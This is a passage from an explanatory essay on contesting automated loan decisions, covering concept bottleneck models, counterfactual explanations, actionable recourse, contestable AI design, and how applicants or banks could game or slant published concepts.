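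Another practice is to label every example of a class with the concepts that most of its members have. Most black terns have black underparts, so every black tern in the training data is labelled as having them. The model may then recognise a black tern with white underparts only if it gets the colour wrong, so a person who corrects the colour could cause the model to misidentify the bird. This could be serious when the decisions are about people, because those who differ from the typical case may have the most reason to contest them.

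The effect of corrections also depends on who makes them. In the robot tests, a simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting. A bank that uses a language model to handle complaints should therefore check the model's accuracy on the concepts people dispute. Corrections by people often have little effect too. In the experiment by Furby and colleagues, skin specialists changed concepts 93 times, and the model's diagnosis changed 14 times.

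### Was the decision wrong, or should she change something?

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommended the kind of statement that the Court of Justice later suggested. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant either that it would have lent to her if her debt burden had been 0.56 or less, or that it would have done so if her reliability had been 0.65 or more. The statement about debt would lead her to check her loan records, where she could find the duplicate, but the one about reliability would not. Such statements protect trade secrets, but the bank chooses which facts to mention.

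*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) searches for the smallest set of concept corrections that would change the result. A reviewer can then see which values decided the case and are most worth checking, but not whether any of them is wrong.

Recourse is a person's ability to get a better result from the same model by changing things within her control. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turn this into a calculation. For a person with features *x*, software looks for the cheapest action *a* that reverses the decision:

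$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

The set of actions *A*(*x*) contains only changes that are possible for this person, so it rules out becoming younger or owning half a credit card. If no action in the set would change the decision, the software proves that the model offers the person no recourse. In an invented example, the software shows that a refused applicant could change the decision by reducing her credit cards from five to three or her debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

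This calculation relies on the bank's data being correct. The bank would use it to advise the applicant with the duplicate loan to cut her repayments from €2,400 a month to €1,680, although she pays only €1,200. If she followed that advice, she would be trying to solve a problem she doesn't have, and the refusal would stand in the meantime. If she contests the decision instead, she argues that it was wrong when the bank made it.

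A person can also contest a decision using facts she cannot change. Recourse is limited to things she can change and, as Bjøru and colleagues note, concerns only future outcomes. If a model rejects everyone over 60, a 62-year-old has no recourse, but she can still object that her age should not count. Ustun and colleagues say that the actions they compute are not the principal reasons for a decision. If a bank sends only a list of such actions, an applicant gets useful advice for a future application but very little basis for an appeal.

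### What the explanation cannot supply

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes four ways a company could handle a challenge to a decision under European law. A person could make a new decision without the model, or make one using the model's assessment and the applicant's objections. A person could also check the data and let the model decide again, or the model could decide again with nobody involved. An explanation may help the applicant find wrong data or a poor inference in all of these procedures except the first, which doesn't use the model.

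Rerunning the model with the applicant's corrected debt burden would get her the loan. The model can't take her sister's guarantee into account, so for that she needs a reviewer who is allowed to overrule the output. She also needs a deadline, since winning after three months is no use if the seller has already found another buyer. If she disputes the weighting, someone on her side needs access to past repayment records. Even a perfect explanation of the bank's concepts doesn't guarantee her any of these.

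Contestable AI systems are designed so that people can challenge them. Researchers who study these systems treat explanations as one part of a larger procedure. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) lists explanations alongside safeguards, interactive control, requests for human review and tools for outside scrutiny.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people judged an imagined loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight alone had an effect. The participants' comments showed why such a procedure is hard to design. People wanted to understand the decision without being flooded with information, to have a human involved without a long wait, and to have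 the bank consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently. Because none of them had been refused a real loan in the study, their answers show what seems fair to an outsider, not which objections succeed.

### Gaming the concepts, and choosing flattering ones

A bank that publishes its concepts and weights also tells applicants what to fake. Another suggestion in Ustun and colleagues' example is to open a savings account and a retirement account. Someone could open both with a few euros without becoming more likely to repay a loan. The researchers acknowledge that features people can't change may make a model harder to manipulate, but relying on such features leaves some people with no recourse.

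Correcting a value is safer for the bank than rewarding a change in behaviour, because the bank can ask for proof. For example, a loan statement shows whether a loan appears twice. A concept like "reliability" is riskier if the bank infers it from the wording of a letter. Applicants could learn to write the kind of letter the bank favours, and an honest applicant would have no document to prove the bank wrong.

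The bank can also manipulate the explanation, for example by choosing which concepts it uses. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) shows that several sets of concepts can explain the same data, and proposes letting an expert pick the one that best fits their expectations. This makes sense for a doctor who wants a model she can understand, but a bank could use the same freedom to choose the set that sounds most respectable. If years at an address and postcode together predict repayment, the bank could call the result "stability" rather than "lives in a poor district", and few applicants would object to being judged on stability. Bjøru and colleagues warn that strategically restricting what an explanation covers can bias it, and that people may find explanations easier to understand when they confirm what they already believe.

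Listing the data under each concept would reveal that some names are too flattering. A regulator could also show people outside the bank the files of applicants with high and low "stability", without the label, and ask how the two groups differ. If most answer that one group lives in poorer districts, the bank should have to say so in its letters.
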